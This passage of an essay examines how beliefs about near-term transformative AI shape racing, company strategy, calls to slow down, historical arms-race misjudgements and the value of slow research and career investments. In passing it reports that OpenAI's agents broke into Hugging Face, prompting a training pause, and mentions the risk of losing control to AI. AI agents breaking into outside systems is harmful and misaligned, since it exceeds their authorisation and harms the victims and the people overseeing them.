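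They represent the choice with payoffs, whose exact sizes don't matter. These are the payoffs for one of two countries:

| | Rival holds back | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Country holds back | 3 | 0 |
| Country races | 4 | 2 |

The country does better by racing whatever the rival does, and the rival faces the same choice. In this *prisoner's dilemma*, both race and each gets 2, although each would get 3 if both held back.

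Supporters of racing can add that safety researchers need advanced AI to study and to help with their work, so slowing AI progress would also slow safety research. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum reply that if racing doubled the speed of AI development, for example, researchers would have only half as long to use and study each generation of AI before a more powerful one replaced it.

They also point out that knowing how to make an AI obey its developers would not prevent a dictator from misusing it, or a rival from starting a war to stop it. Preventing those things takes laws and treaties, which researchers can't speed up by building better AI. Much safety research consists of testing whether an AI is dangerous, which is of little use to a country that would keep developing the AI even if the tests showed it was.

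For these reasons they lower the payoff from 2 to 1 when both countries race. This change alone gives neither country a reason to leave the race, because 1 is still better than 0.

Racing stops being the best choice in every case only if a country that races alone gets less than 3, because then it would rather hold back when its rival does. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum give some reasons to think this might be true. A small lead may not be enough to dominate anyone, spies can steal a finished model, and a rival who is about to lose can sabotage or bomb a data centre. If they're right, each country should hold back as long as it expects the other to. Telling Americans that China is certain to race could then start a race that neither country wanted.

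In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) write that China does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence, and contrast this with President Trump's declaration "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" They warn that the United States could lose the race, that fear of losing could lead to war, and that both countries could lose control to AI. They want the United States to improve AI safety on its own as well as through agreements.

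The argument for racing is strongest if AI is very near. China's intentions could change or differ from what they seem, and supporters of racing will say that if the United States guesses wrong about them, it may never get a second chance. If AI is fifteen years away, however, a country that holds back has time to see what its rival does and respond.

### Companies that build AI because it is dangerous

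Anthropic is the clearest case of people who feared powerful AI and decided to build it. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, defends this decision in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). He argues that many organisations can build powerful AI, so it matters how they do it. He says a careful company can publish safety methods that others adopt and make rivals compete to look responsible. When recruits accept a job at Anthropic because of one of its safety practices, Amodei asks them to tell the companies they turned down. He says that after a few do, those companies become much more interested in the practice.

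Amodei calls this a "Race to the Top" and says it doesn't mean hurrying to build safe AI before someone else builds unsafe AI. But he admits it works better for a company in the lead, and that "being ahead also accelerates the field".

In a 2023 online exchange, one critic guessed that Anthropic's existence had already brought transformative AI forward by three to five months. The critic thought OpenAI had released ChatGPT and GPT-4 earlier than it would have without Anthropic, and that one more company made a real difference because so few were near the front of the field. The critic expected the effect to grow as the earlier releases attracted more money and talent.

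A defender of the careful-company strategy answered that releasing a product three months early doesn't bring transformative AI forward by three months, because research would have continued in the meantime. GPT-4 would have been just as impressive whenever ChatGPT came out, and a later release would also have delayed politicians' interest in regulating AI. The defender had worried more about acceleration in mid-2022, before ChatGPT, but thought that by 2023 one more careful company would add little to the race.

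Both were guessing, and the defender is probably right that delaying a product launch delays the final date by less time. But by Amodei's reasoning even a few months matter, because an extra year or two could greatly reduce the danger.

The usual defence, that rivals were already racing, is partly right, because OpenAI and Google would have competed without Anthropic. But in the race model, going from two teams to three raises the risk of disaster from zero to 33% if nobody knows any team's capability, *µ* is 2 and enmity is 1. All the teams in the model have the same motives, so it leaves out Anthropic's hope of making the others more careful. Anthropic's existence is good for safety only if that influence outweighs the extra competition, and nobody has measured either.

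Quartz (2026) reports that in June Anthropic argued against pausing alone because this would only change who leads. It said a credible slowdown would need several leading developers in several countries to stop under the same conditions and verify that the others had stopped. This is a reasonable argument for a company already at the front, but it also shows how a founder's bet on urgency can limit the company's later choices. Karpf (2026) adds in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that Anthropic is winning the race it wants to slow down, and doubts that the industry should regulate itself.

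### Do early dates bring in investors?

Some people who publish early forecasts have worried that believing AI is near could feed a race. A commenter on *Enough about AI timelines* (Elmore, 2025) asked why people concerned about safety were trying to convince the public that AI was near. An investor who believed the date but didn't care about the risk would presumably rush to put money into AI.

Ben West, the corresponding author on a paper he thought Elmore might have had in mind, had shared this fear before publication but didn't think it had come true. He noticed no jump in the chipmaker Nvidia's share price. He said most venture capital funds are too small to invest in the leading AI companies, so investors who expected AI revenues to soar wanted to fund start-ups that build products on existing models. In his experience, few people sincerely believe that AI could soon make a global dictatorship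 possible without being frightened by it, so persuading people of short timelines mostly meant persuading them to care about the risk.

West pointed out that the people who contacted him may not be typical. A single paper could also contribute to a wave of investment without moving Nvidia's share price on the day it came out. His evidence is reassuring about careful forecasts that explain the danger, but less so about an essay like *Situational Awareness*, which told readers that the prize was enormous and that a rival might take it.

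Elmore, who leads the campaign group PauseAI US, thinks arguments about exactly when AI will arrive are mostly a distraction. She wants to stop the development of more powerful AI until it is safe, whether AI is three years away or ten. She thinks people need to hear that AI is dangerous and what they can do about it, and that the message "NO TIME" adds little.

### Urgency as a reason to slow down

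In 2026 the belief that AI was near also led to the most serious calls yet to slow it down. OpenAI paused its model training after its agents broke into Hugging Face, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that companies might have to pace AI development to give society time to adapt.

A week after OpenAI revealed the break-in, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed a statement called "Pacing the Frontier" (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). They wrote that every company and country was under "intense competitive pressure" not to slow down alone (reproduced in Mowshowitz, *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*). They asked the US government to support an international effort to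 develop the tools for slowing down together, but did not ask anyone to slow down yet.

The request for ways to verify that a rival has stopped training makes sense whether AI arrives in 2028 or 2040. Verification addresses the problem in the payoff table, where a country holds back only if it trusts its rival to do the same.

By September, others wanted to go further. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, hoped that voluntary slowdowns would become common until companies agreed on safety standards (Sloan, 2026, *Pacing consensus*). The lead lawmakers behind three state AI safety laws urged AI companies to agree immediately on a framework for pacing (New York State Assembly, 2026).

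In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Amodei then called for a slowdown. His reasons were that AI had been speeding up its own development since about the summer, and that a more capable group of agents behaving like the ones that attacked Hugging Face could cause a catastrophe. He proposed placing outside evaluators in every leading company, agreeing on limits among democratic countries, and trying to coordinate with China.

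In November Amodei added proposals for legislation, including a speed limit on using AI to build better AI. *Anthropic's next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Anthropic delayed its next model by six weeks and moved more than 100 staff to safety work. Anthropic also promised to wait 14 days before using a new leading model to improve future ones. *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0'* (Parekh, 2026) reports that Amodei wants the law to require a wait of 60 to 90 days.

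Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, finds the 14-day wait almost too inadequate for words, and supposes that extremely powerful AI is six model generations away. Six waits of 14 days would then total 12 weeks, while six waits of 60 to 90 days would total between a year and 18 months, close to the extra year or two that Amodei thinks would help so much. The longer total is an upper estimate, because a company could keep using its older models for research during each wait.

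These proposals don't end the race. Amodei still rejects a general pause, partly because he thinks authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, and he still wants chip export controls. The people who are slowing down also expect AI very soon, so if 2028 passes without a catastrophe, they may find it harder to defend restraint to their investors.

Amodei thinks it made little sense to pause in 2023, because researchers couldn't learn much about the dangers from the weak AI of that time. He compares studying it to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. If he is right, a company that sped up AI in 2023 lost time that was of relatively little use for safety research, and could make up for it by slowing down near the critical period. But it could do so only if competition still allowed it. A company that attracts rivals and investors in the early years has more of them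 to persuade to accept a slowdown later.

Calls to slow down can also come too early. A commenter on Elmore's post cited the researcher Carl Shulman's argument that pushing for a pause too soon might spoil the chance of getting one when it matters most. Elmore replied that trying to time the push was too clever. She argued that people need years to get used to the idea, and that a frightening incident will help the cause only if they have already heard that a pause could prevent the next one.

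Events in 2026 fit Elmore's view somewhat better. The 2023 call for a six-month pause failed, but company heads still backed a slowdown three years later, after AI had alarmed them. Nobody can tell whether the earlier call made this easier or whether they would have backed a slowdown anyway.

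## Two arms races based on a mistaken fear of falling behind

Twice in the twentieth century, leading American experts pushed their country into a crash weapons programme because they mistakenly believed a totalitarian enemy was ahead. The AI policy researcher Haydn Belfield describes both cases in *Are you really in a race?* (2022). He fears that people who worry about AI risk will one day back a rush to build AGI because they think a dangerous rival is about to build it first.

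### The German bomb

The physicist Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933 and kept the idea secret for six years. After German scientists split the uranium atom, he began to fear that Hitler would get an atomic bomb. In August 1939 Szilard and Albert Einstein wrote to President Roosevelt to urge an American effort. Little happened until October 1941, when Roosevelt approved the programme that became the Manhattan Project. At its peak in 1944 it used 0.4% of US GDP.

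Germany considered a similar programme. In June 1942 its armaments minister, Albert Speer, met the country's nuclear physicists. Their leader, Werner Heisenberg, was sceptical, and Germany gave up the idea of a bomb, according to the Max Planck Society's *German nuclear scientists express doubts about the feasibility of an atomic bomb*. Belfield adds that Speer and the physicists expected a bomb to take three to four years, too late to affect the war, and that Germany needed the raw materials and workers for other weapons.

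Historians still disagree about whether Germany had an atomic bomb programme. In *Heisenberg, Goudsmit and the German Atomic Bomb*, Walker (1990) contends that it had a real one and that the German scientists knew what they were doing. Others think Germany only researched nuclear power. On either view, Germany never attempted anything on the scale of the American programme.

In late 1944 the physicist Joseph Rotblat learned from a British colleague that there was no German bomb to deter, and he left the Manhattan Project. He was the only scientist to resign for this reason. Germany surrendered in May 1945, and the United States tested its first bomb in July and bombed Hiroshima and Nagasaki in August. The Soviet Union tested its own bomb in 1949, with much help from spies inside the American project.

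Belfield thinks the scientists may have brought nuclear weapons forward by about a decade. He argues that the United States would probably not have made such an effort without their lobbying, and that the cost would have been harder to justify in peacetime. If the bomb had come in the mid-1950s, Stalin would have been dead, and the great powers might have agreed more easily on controls.

The decade is a guess, though. Physicists in several countries knew about fission by 1939, and some government might well have paid for a bomb soon after the war. One reader of the essay pointed out that it could have been Stalin's government.

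### The missile gap

An intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM) can carry a nuclear warhead from one continent to another in about half an hour. The Soviet Union first tested one successfully in August 1957 and launched the Sputnik satellite in October. In November a committee advising President Eisenhower warned of a coming Soviet lead in missiles, which people soon called the "missile gap". Americans feared that the Soviet Union could destroy most of their bombers on the ground and leave the United States unable to strike back.

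That same month, American intelligence agencies estimated that the Soviet Union could have 500 ICBMs by the end of 1962, or a year earlier with a crash effort. The journalist Fred Kaplan traces this number to the Air Force, which had predicted about 500 Soviet long-range bombers a few years earlier. When the bombers did not appear, he writes, its analysts essentially kept the number and changed "bombers" to "ICBMs". Kaplan's chapter is reprinted in Bird and Bird's *Penetrating the Iron Curtain*, a collection of CIA papers and commentary.

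Analysts repeated the figure in 1958, in an estimate published as the State Department's *Soviet Capabilities in Guided Missiles and Space Vehicles*. They explained in a footnote that they had chosen the number arbitrarily to give some measure of what Soviet industry could produce, not to forecast how many missiles the country would have. The Arms Control Association's *The Missile Gap Myth and Its Progeny* argues that much of the scare came from comparing the missiles the Soviet Union could build with the ones the United States planned to build.

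By February 1960 the agencies were making real forecasts, and these were still far too high. A CIA history in Bird and Bird's collection compares them with the number of launchers that later analysis found:

| Date | Actual Soviet launchers | Air Force forecast | Forecast by most agencies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Middle of 1960 | 4 | 35 | 35 |
| Middle of 1961 | 4 | 185 | 140 to 200 |
| Middle of 1962 | 38 | 385 | 250 to 350 |
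| Middle of 1963 | 91 | 640 | 350 to 450 |

The United States had about forty ICBMs in 1961, roughly ten times as many as the Soviet Union. It had also deployed its first in September 1959, four months before the Soviet Union did.

Belfield, relying on the memoirs of the nuclear strategist Daniel Ellsberg, writes that a 1961 intelligence estimate found exactly four Soviet missiles. That was the true number, but declassified documents show that officials at the time were less sure of it than Ellsberg remembered. In June 1961 the main estimate was still 50 to 100 launchers. In September the intelligence agencies cut it to between 10 and 25 in the State Department's *Strength and Deployment of Soviet Long Range Ballistic Missile Forces* (1961), though the Air Force still estimated about 50.

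Belfield thinks the scare brought the development and stockpiling of ICBMs forward by around five years. That estimate seems too high for the first missiles. Time's *What About the Missile Gap?*, written during the scare, reported that American missile work had been moving fast since 1953, when scientists found a way to make a small nuclear warhead. The first American ICBM was ready less than two years after the 1957 warning, so most of the work on it must have come earlier. The scare could more easily have affected how many missiles the country went on to build.

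The claim that the Soviet Union wasn't racing is also only partly true. By the agencies' account, Soviet leaders decided in about 1958 to deploy very few of their first ICBMs because they were too cumbersome, and to hurry on with a better model. By 1972 they had about 1,500 launchers. American analysts were badly wrong about the date but right that a large force was coming, although it may have been partly a response to the American build-up. How much the United States drove the arms race is still disputed. *Is There A (New) Strategic Arms Race?* (Trachtenberg, 2020) cites work from the 1970s by the strategist Albert Wohlstetter, who found that the United States did not start it. But Wohlstetter was hardly neutral, since he had helped raise the alarm in the 1950s.

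### The mood at RAND

Wohlstetter and Ellsberg both worked at RAND, a research organisation in California that advised the Air Force. Ellsberg, who later leaked the Pentagon Papers, arrived in the summer of 1958, when the predictions were at their worst. He worked seventy-hour weeks, and his colleagues talked about nothing but work at lunch. He recalled "the burden of believing we knew more about the dangers ahead" than the generals, Congress or even the president. He told his former Harvard adviser that he would gladly do the job without pay.

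RAND offered a very generous retirement plan, but Ellsberg and another analyst, Alain Enthoven, didn't join it because neither thought he was likely to live long enough to collect. Both were in their late twenties at the time, and Ellsberg lived to be 92.

Belfield has heard people in AI risk say the same things about pensions and working for free. This doesn't show that they are wrong about AI. The RAND analysts had reason to fear nuclear war. President Kennedy later estimated that the odds of war during the Cuban missile crisis of 1962 had been between one in three and even. But the main danger turned out to be different from the one the analysts were working on. Ellsberg came to think that he and his colleagues had distracted people from the risks of the arms race itself and helped make those risks worse.

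RAND's analysts also tested whether their conclusions would hold if the Soviet Union had 250 missiles, or even 150, instead of 500. They didn't know that the Army and Navy were predicting only 50 by mid-1961. After 1958 the CIA had stopped sending the full estimates to outside contractors, so RAND saw only the Air Force's figures, or even higher ones from the Air Force's own bomber command. AI researchers can read far more of the evidence themselves, but someone whose friends all expect AI by 2028 may similarly feel cautious for allowing for a delay until 2031, without ever considering 2045.

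### Were they wrong to race?

Some critics accuse Belfield of relying on hindsight. One reader argued that nobody in 1940 could rule out a German bomb, and that a Nazi monopoly on nuclear weapons might have been permanent. Even a small chance of such a monopoly could justify an enormous effort, which is the same reasoning as the leverage wager.

Belfield largely agrees about the bomb. He calls the scientists "arguably right, ex ante", that is, given what they knew at the time. Later in 2022, the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Why policy makers should beware claims of new 'arms races'* went further and called them "surely right" to press for the project in 1942. The fear had some basis. According to one technical reconstruction, Germany might have built a few plutonium bombs if it had begun a determined effort by about mid-1940. That was still possible when Szilard and Einstein wrote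 their letter. It was probably too late by the time Roosevelt approved the American project, but nobody in Washington could have known that.

The decision looks worse in late 1944. Another reader noted that the other scientists at Los Alamos, where the bomb was designed, could have known what Rotblat knew but stayed. Some may have had other reasons by then, such as ending the war with Japan. But many had joined to stop Hitler, and once that reason was gone, a decision that was right in 1942 needed a new justification.

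The fear of a missile gap is harder to excuse, because the government already had evidence against it. A country needs many test flights before it can rely on a new missile. A panel advising the CIA expected 20 to 30 more Soviet tests between November 1958 and July 1959, but by late August there had been only 15. Eisenhower also asked an aide to find out what had happened to the hundreds of Soviet bombers forecast earlier. He learned how that forecast had gone wrong and felt safer resisting the new one.

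Political and financial interests worked against him. Higher estimates of Soviet missile numbers meant a bigger budget for the Air Force. One senator claimed that the Soviets had conducted secret tests, and the source for those claims worked for the company that made America's ICBM. John F. Kennedy campaigned on the missile gap in 1960. He received a CIA briefing on Soviet missiles that July, as Day explains in *Of myths and missiles*, but definitive proof that the gap did not exist came only in late 1961.

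### Mistakes in the other direction

A third reader objected that two cases of exaggerated fear don't show that exaggeration is the usual mistake. Belfield himself mentions that the United States underestimated the Soviet Union, expecting it to take about a decade to build an atomic bomb when it took four years from the end of the war. He replied that he wasn't claiming a general pattern, but wanted people to have a story in mind that would make them stop and check.

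This is a fair defence, but it means the cases show only that brilliant, well-meaning people can be wrong about a race. They give no reason to think that a particular warning about AI is more likely to be too early than too late.

Each kind of mistake can also lead to the other. The head of American naval intelligence had refused for years to believe that the Soviet Union had tested an atomic bomb. When the Navy later gave low estimates of Soviet missiles, other analysts ignored them, partly because of this history and partly because the Navy was competing with the Air Force for money. The Navy's estimates turned out to be much closer to the truth. People who wrongly say that a danger is far away can lose credibility too, and others may then ignore them when they are right.

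### A near rival and a near technology

Both of Belfield's cases are about how close an enemy was to having a weapon, whereas AI timelines are mainly about how soon anyone could build the technology. The Manhattan Project scientists were right about how soon a bomb could be built. Roosevelt approved the programme in October 1941, and it produced a bomb in less than four years. Even the Germans' guess of three to four years was about right for a country willing to fund the work. The Germans and the Americans mostly disagreed about whether a bomb was worth the cost in the middle of a war.

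The two arms races offer little evidence about whether transformative AI will arrive in 2028 or 2040. They are more relevant when someone who expects AI soon concludes that a rival must be about to build it. That conclusion can be wrong even if AI does arrive soon. If AI is far off, the mistake may be less dangerous in one way, because hurrying won't produce superintelligence next year. But a race that starts too early leaves more time for rivals, secrecy and mistrust to build up.

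The analogy is also weaker because much of the AI race is real competition between American companies. Belfield pictured a government project costing about $84 billion a year, the same share of GDP as the Manhattan Project at its peak. Companies now spend more than that on data centres because they expect to make money. AI scientists therefore have less power to prevent a race than Szilard's generation did, but they may still have a lot of influence over whether it becomes a race between governments. It is unclear whether China is rushing to build superintelligence, and a false belief that it is could push the US government to race, as the fear of a German bomb did.

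### What checking would have been worth

Suppose, using made-up numbers, that there is a 20% chance a rival is racing. Racing does 100 units of good if the rival is racing and 10 units of harm if it isn't. Someone who can't find out should race, since the expected value is 0.2 × 100 − 0.8 × 10 = 12. Someone who could find out for certain would race only if the rival was racing, for an expected value of 0.2 × 100 = 20. The information is therefore worth 8 units, even though racing is the right choice without it.

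Real intelligence is less reliable. If the check never reports a rival that doesn't exist but misses a real one 10% of the time, it is still worth 6 units. If it misses a real one 40% of the time, it is worth nothing, because the risk of false reassurance cancels out the benefit. The Air Force could keep arguing for so long that there was a missile gap because intelligence could miss real missiles. To disprove the gap, analysts had to show that there were no missiles anywhere in a huge and secretive country.

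Better evidence finally settled the question. In August 1960 the first successful American spy satellite photographed more of the Soviet Union than all 24 earlier spy-plane flights combined. In spring 1961 a Soviet colonel, Oleg Penkovsky, told the CIA and the British that Khrushchev was bluffing. By September, satellite photographs had shown that many suspected missile sites were not missile sites.

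Knowing in 1942 that Hitler had given up on building a bomb could have been worth even more, because most of the Manhattan Project's money had yet to be spent. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists argues that this knowledge could have freed vast resources for the war and delayed nuclear weapons. But the report might have been a trick, and Hitler could have changed his mind, so a cautious president might have kept a smaller programme going and continued to watch Germany.

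For AI, Belfield suggests tracking a rival's computing power and government spending, and watching for top researchers who suddenly stop publishing. Large data centres are hard to hide, but software is harder to check than missiles, and the researcher Missy Cummings has warned that a country can fake progress in AI fairly easily. Satellite images also can't show how far away superintelligence is, so a government might learn that its rival has no crash programme and still not know whether superintelligence is three years away or thirty.

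Finding out that the fear was mistaken also helps only if people are prepared to act on what they learn. No one left the Manhattan Project with Rotblat, and officials threatened to deport him if he told his colleagues why he was leaving. The United States did not slow its missile programme in 1961, after the gap had disappeared. By then many people's jobs, budgets and reputations depended on the race. Anyone who joins an AI race out of fear of a rival would do well to write down beforehand what evidence would make them leave.

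## Research, institutions and training that need years

Someone who is sure that transformative AI will arrive by 2029 has little reason to start a doctorate, found an academic field or run for a state legislature, because none of these would produce results in time. If AI arrives in 2040 instead, that person will have missed thirteen years in which the work could have grown, and no amount of money in 2037 could make up for them. Most of this loss is opportunity cost rather than backfire.

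### Work that extra people can't speed up

A task needs serial time when its steps have to follow one another. Suppose a project contains $W$ person-years of work and its longest chain of dependent steps takes $S$ years. The time that $n$ people need is at least

$$T = \max\left(\frac{W}{n},\ S\right)$$

Hiring more people shrinks only the first term.

One researcher in *alignment*, the attempt to make AI pursue the goals its developers intend, illustrates this with invented numbers. In the example, solving the problem takes 1,000 person-years. Of these, 900 split into five-year pieces, which 180 people could finish in five years by working in parallel. The other 100 form four chains of 25 years each. One person can work on each chain, and adding more people would not speed it up, so even with 1,000 researchers the project takes 25 years. If AI is 26 years away, a company that brings it forward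 by two years prevents the project from finishing in time, even if the company's work also helps researchers finish all of the other 900 person-years.

A commenter objected that the examples of slow work all came from mathematics and theory. Engineers can divide their work much more easily, the commenter argued, which is why technology often advances so quickly in wartime. The researcher replied that alignment is not yet an engineering problem, because nobody knows what the engineers should build. Somebody has to find the right basic ideas first, and the researcher thought new recruits may not speed that up much. The most talented ones tend to start their own lines of research rather than help finish someone else's.

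No one knows how much of alignment research is serial in this way. The waiting is easier to see in work that depends on other people. A doctorate usually takes four to six years, and graduates may need several more before they can supervise students. Officials who want to run an agency have to hold junior posts first, while colleagues find out whether to trust their judgement. Forethought gives the example of donors who support candidates for state office, some of whom may later win more influential positions, but only after further elections that can't be held early.

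Forethought also expects that a strong AI safety community in China would take a long time to build. Such a community would be more valuable if AI arrives later, because China is then more likely to be among the leaders in AI. Western researchers who don't contact Chinese researchers until the year a dangerous system appears will be asking strangers for sensitive information.

### Ord's slow projects

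Toby Ord's essay for Forethought lists other work that takes years to pay off, including starting a company, building a movement, doing foundational research and changing careers. Ord writes that quicker projects would achieve more than most of these over the next three years, but that some of the slower ones are worth far more over a longer period.

In 2009 Ord and the philosopher William MacAskill launched Giving What We Can, whose members pledge part of their income to charity. Seventeen years later it had more than 10,000 members, and Ord thinks it has achieved thousands of times as much as he would have by giving on his own. About ten years ago he met Allan Dafoe, who was trying to found a field called "AI governance". Ord didn't know what Dafoe was talking about. The field now has hundreds of practitioners, and many governments want their help. Ord also hesitated to write *The Precipice*,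 his 2020 book about threats to humanity's survival, because he thought AGI might be too close. He now meets many people who work on those threats because they read the book.

These examples are all successes, recalled by someone who helped bring about two of them. Organisations that folded and books that nobody read also took years, and a fair estimate of what slow work achieves would have to include them. *The Precipice* is still a good example of what can be lost to urgency, because Ord almost didn't write it. After it came out, he made the mistake he had avoided the first time. He thought there was no time for another book, and he now believes he gave that argument too much weight.

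In a 2014 essay, Ord argued that people understand distant dangers less clearly than near ones, so they should often leave detailed research on a particular danger until it is closer. He thought that setting a field's direction, improving one's own abilities and recruiting others should come early, because later work builds on them. Research that requires many successive steps should also start early. He recommended favouring groundwork for a decade, then doing more direct research in the decades after.

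That decade ended in 2024. Someone who accepts Ord's whole argument can conclude that the time for groundwork is over if they expect AI by 2029, but would say that most of that time is still ahead if they expect it in 2045.

Cotton-Barratt (2015), in *Allocating risk mitigation across time*, argued that uncertainty about when each risk will arrive is a reason, other things being equal, to prefer working earlier and working on risks that might come early. This favours urgent work on AI, but it is also a reason not to keep putting off a slow project.

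### The chance that AI arrives first

Ord reconsidered writing another book by working out how likely it was to come too late. An author has to plan a book, find a publisher, write it, wait for it to come out and then wait another year or more for it to influence anyone. That takes about five years. Ord gives transformative AI a one-in-five chance of arriving within that time, so if the book would do $V$ units of good by arriving in time, its expected value is

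$$(1 - 0.2) \times V = 0.8V$$

The book keeps 80% of its value, so a project that pays off immediately would have to be at least 80% as good to be the better choice. Ord points out that a person's best option is often several times better than their second best. After also allowing for safety work being more neglected today, he guesses that a best option taking five to ten years would remain the best about half the time.

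The answer depends heavily on the forecast. Kokotajlo's median in spring 2026 was 2030, so by that forecast a book begun that spring would keep less than half its value. A slow project would then have to be more than twice as good as a fast one to be the better choice. His group has since shortened its forecasts, which further weakens the case for slow work.

The calculation also assumes that all of the book's value arrives in year five. If AI comes in year six, the book will have had only a year to influence anyone, so 80% is slightly too high. But unfinished work usually has some value. An author two years into a book may have published several useful articles from it, and a doctoral student does research long before graduating.

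### Growth over nine years

Slow projects can also be worth a lot because they grow. Forethought reports that the effective altruism community, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good and that many AI safety researchers came from, has historically grown by 10% to 25% a year. From 2026 to 2035 that would multiply its size by

$$1.10^{9} \approx 2.4 \qquad \text{to} \qquad 1.25^{9} \approx 7.5$$

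Forethought thinks growth at a similar pace for another 10 to 20 years is not implausible, though a movement can also fizzle out, lose its money or drift from its values.

Suppose the community stops recruiting for two years because everyone is busy with urgent projects, then resumes growing at its usual rate. Nobody would notice much difference in 2028, but in 2035 the community would be 17% smaller than it would otherwise have been if it usually grows 10% a year, and 36% smaller if it usually grows 25%.

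But growth also reduces the value of each additional worker. Suppose that this value is roughly inversely proportional to the size of the field. Someone recruited today might lead to 7.5 people in 2035, but each of them would add only 1/7.5 as much as a worker does now, so the two effects cancel out. Recruiting beats direct work only if the new people bring in others faster than the field grows anyway, or if work in 2035 matters more for another reason, such as being closer to the critical period.

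The same assumption makes long training much harder to justify. A commenter in a discussion of doctorates thought the AI safety community was growing by more than 40% a year. At that rate, a student who spent five years on a doctorate would return to a field more than five times as large, and the doctorate would have to make them more than five times as productive to be worthwhile.

This argument is the best one for doing direct work on AI safety now, but it is probably overstated, because a larger field also has better mentors, more data and more teams for newcomers to join. Doctoral students also contribute while they study. Many people who join a fast-growing field are beginners, so researchers with five years' experience might be scarcer in 2032 than one would expect from the field's size.

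### Is a master's degree worth two years?

One writer, on leave from a master's degree, worked through a case that combines these considerations. Someone can take a policy job in January 2027 or spend 2027 and 2028 on a master's in public policy. The degree would make them 40% more effective in each later year until the end of 2036, after which the rest of their career matters more. Otherwise their effectiveness stays the same.

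If they simply assume that transformative AI will arrive at the end of 2033, the job and the degree are equally valuable. The job gives them seven years of work. The degree leaves five years, each worth 1.4 times as much, which also comes to seven.

The writer thinks using a distribution of arrival dates is much better than using a single date, but that it still leaves out when people will make the important decisions about AI. A career matters most in those years, and some of them come after very powerful AI arrives. Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at the AI safety group Redwood Research, gave a 50% chance that AI research would be fully automated by March 2031, but placed 40% of the important decisions after 2036.

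The writer then adjusted Greenblatt's shares for leverage. Because early work is more neglected and easier to aim, they counted work before 2029 three times as heavily as work from 2029 to 2036. Work after 2036 counted a third as much.

| Period | Share of important decisions | Leverage multiplier | Product | Final weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before 2029 | 15% | 3 | 45 | 44% |
| 2029 to 2032 | 25% | 1 | 25 | 24% |
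| 2033 to 2036 | 20% | 1 | 20 | 19% |
| After 2036 | 40% | 1/3 | 13.3 | 13% |

The products add up to 103.3, and dividing each by that total gives the final weight.

Without the leverage multipliers, the degree scores slightly higher by the end of 2036, with 1.4 × (25 + 20) = 63 points to the job's 15 + 25 + 20 = 60. With the final weights, the job scores 44 + 24 + 19 = 87 points and the degree only about 60. After 2036 the two are equal. The degree scores lower because its holder misses the two years that carry almost half the weight, and a 40% improvement afterwards can't make up for that.

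The result depends mostly on the early multiplier of 3. If the multiplier were below 1.2, the degree would again be the better choice. With a multiplier of 3, the degree would be better if fewer than about 6% of the important decisions fell before 2029, or if it more than doubled the person's effectiveness instead of raising it by 40%. A professional degree probably doesn't double most people's effectiveness, but it might for someone who can't get a policy job without one. Extending the degree's benefits beyond 2036 would not be enough to change the result.

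The writer adapted the multipliers from the median answers to a somewhat different question in a 2024 staff survey at Coefficient Giving, a large charitable funder, and says they may be completely wrong. The writer doesn't conclude that nobody should get a master's, and isn't sure that the field as a whole divides its effort very differently from what these weights suggest. A master's can also be useful in many possible futures.

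### Where money has gone since 2025

If people are neglecting slow work, grants should eventually reflect it. The *AI safety funder bulletin* lists eleven funders that together expected to give roughly $1.8 billion in 2026, more than three times what they gave in 2025, although it counts some grants twice. It doesn't separate grants that should produce results within two years from those that might take ten, so these totals can't show whether the share going to slow work has changed.

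More than half of the money comes from Coefficient Giving, formerly called Open Philanthropy. According to its *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity*, it committed $168 million to technical AI safety, security and building the field in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, and was on track for more than $1 billion in 2026. It approves grants faster, partly because the head of this work now expects AI sooner.

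Coefficient Giving has also started a team to plan for transformative AI arriving within a few years. The staff page *Claire Zabel* shows that the team's head ran the organisation's field-building programme from 2018 to 2024, so one experienced person has moved from slow work to urgent work. But the other AI teams still plan for a range of arrival dates, and the head of grantmaking thinks most of the work is worth doing even if AI comes late.

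*AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers* describes a similar change on one grantmaking team. As its members came to expect AI sooner, they put more effort into finding a founder for each missing project and getting it running quickly. The projects they wanted included extra outside auditors for AI companies and technology for verifying agreements, both of which would also be useful in 2040.

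A grant made quickly can fund work that takes years. Twelve days after first speaking with the mathematician Jacob Tsimerman, Coefficient Giving approved $10 million for him to set up an institute that encourages top mathematicians to work on AI safety. The institute will probably need years to change what mathematicians study. Coefficient Giving argues for moving quickly partly because organisations need time to hire and make plans, so money is worth more to them today than in two years.

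Its total has also grown about sixfold since 2024. Even if slow work now received half its former share, it would get about three times as much money as before. Slow work is therefore unlikely to run short of money. It could more plausibly run short of experienced people, since Coefficient Giving says there are more promising projects than people to work on them. In Qureshi (2026), a podcast interview about careers, Benjamin Todd said that the AI evaluator METR had about 30 potentially valuable projects but enough staff for only one or two per quarter. At that rate, the projects would take about four to seven and a half years.

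Someone who decided in 2021 that there was no time to train researchers would have helped cause this shortage. The usual remedy, hiring the best available people for the most urgent projects, can make the shortage worse if it takes them away from teaching others.

### Career advice and training

In 2025, 80,000 Hours, which advises people on careers that do good, decided to concentrate on AGI. It thought AGI by 2030 was plausible and called the decision "taking a bet" that might not succeed. It also suggested that other people and organisations consider whether to choose work that has its effect sooner.

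One critic replied that 80,000 Hours had spent thirteen years becoming a trusted source of advice on many problems, with a prominent place in search results. The critic thought this position would be hard to rebuild once given up, and that newer projects could not fill the gap quickly. If AI comes late, the decision to give it up could backfire. A staff member answered that the old advice would stay online and that work on pandemics and nuclear weapons remained important, partly because AI affects both.

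80,000 Hours kept at least one slow project, a book version of its career guide that was nearly finished. The book came out in May 2026.

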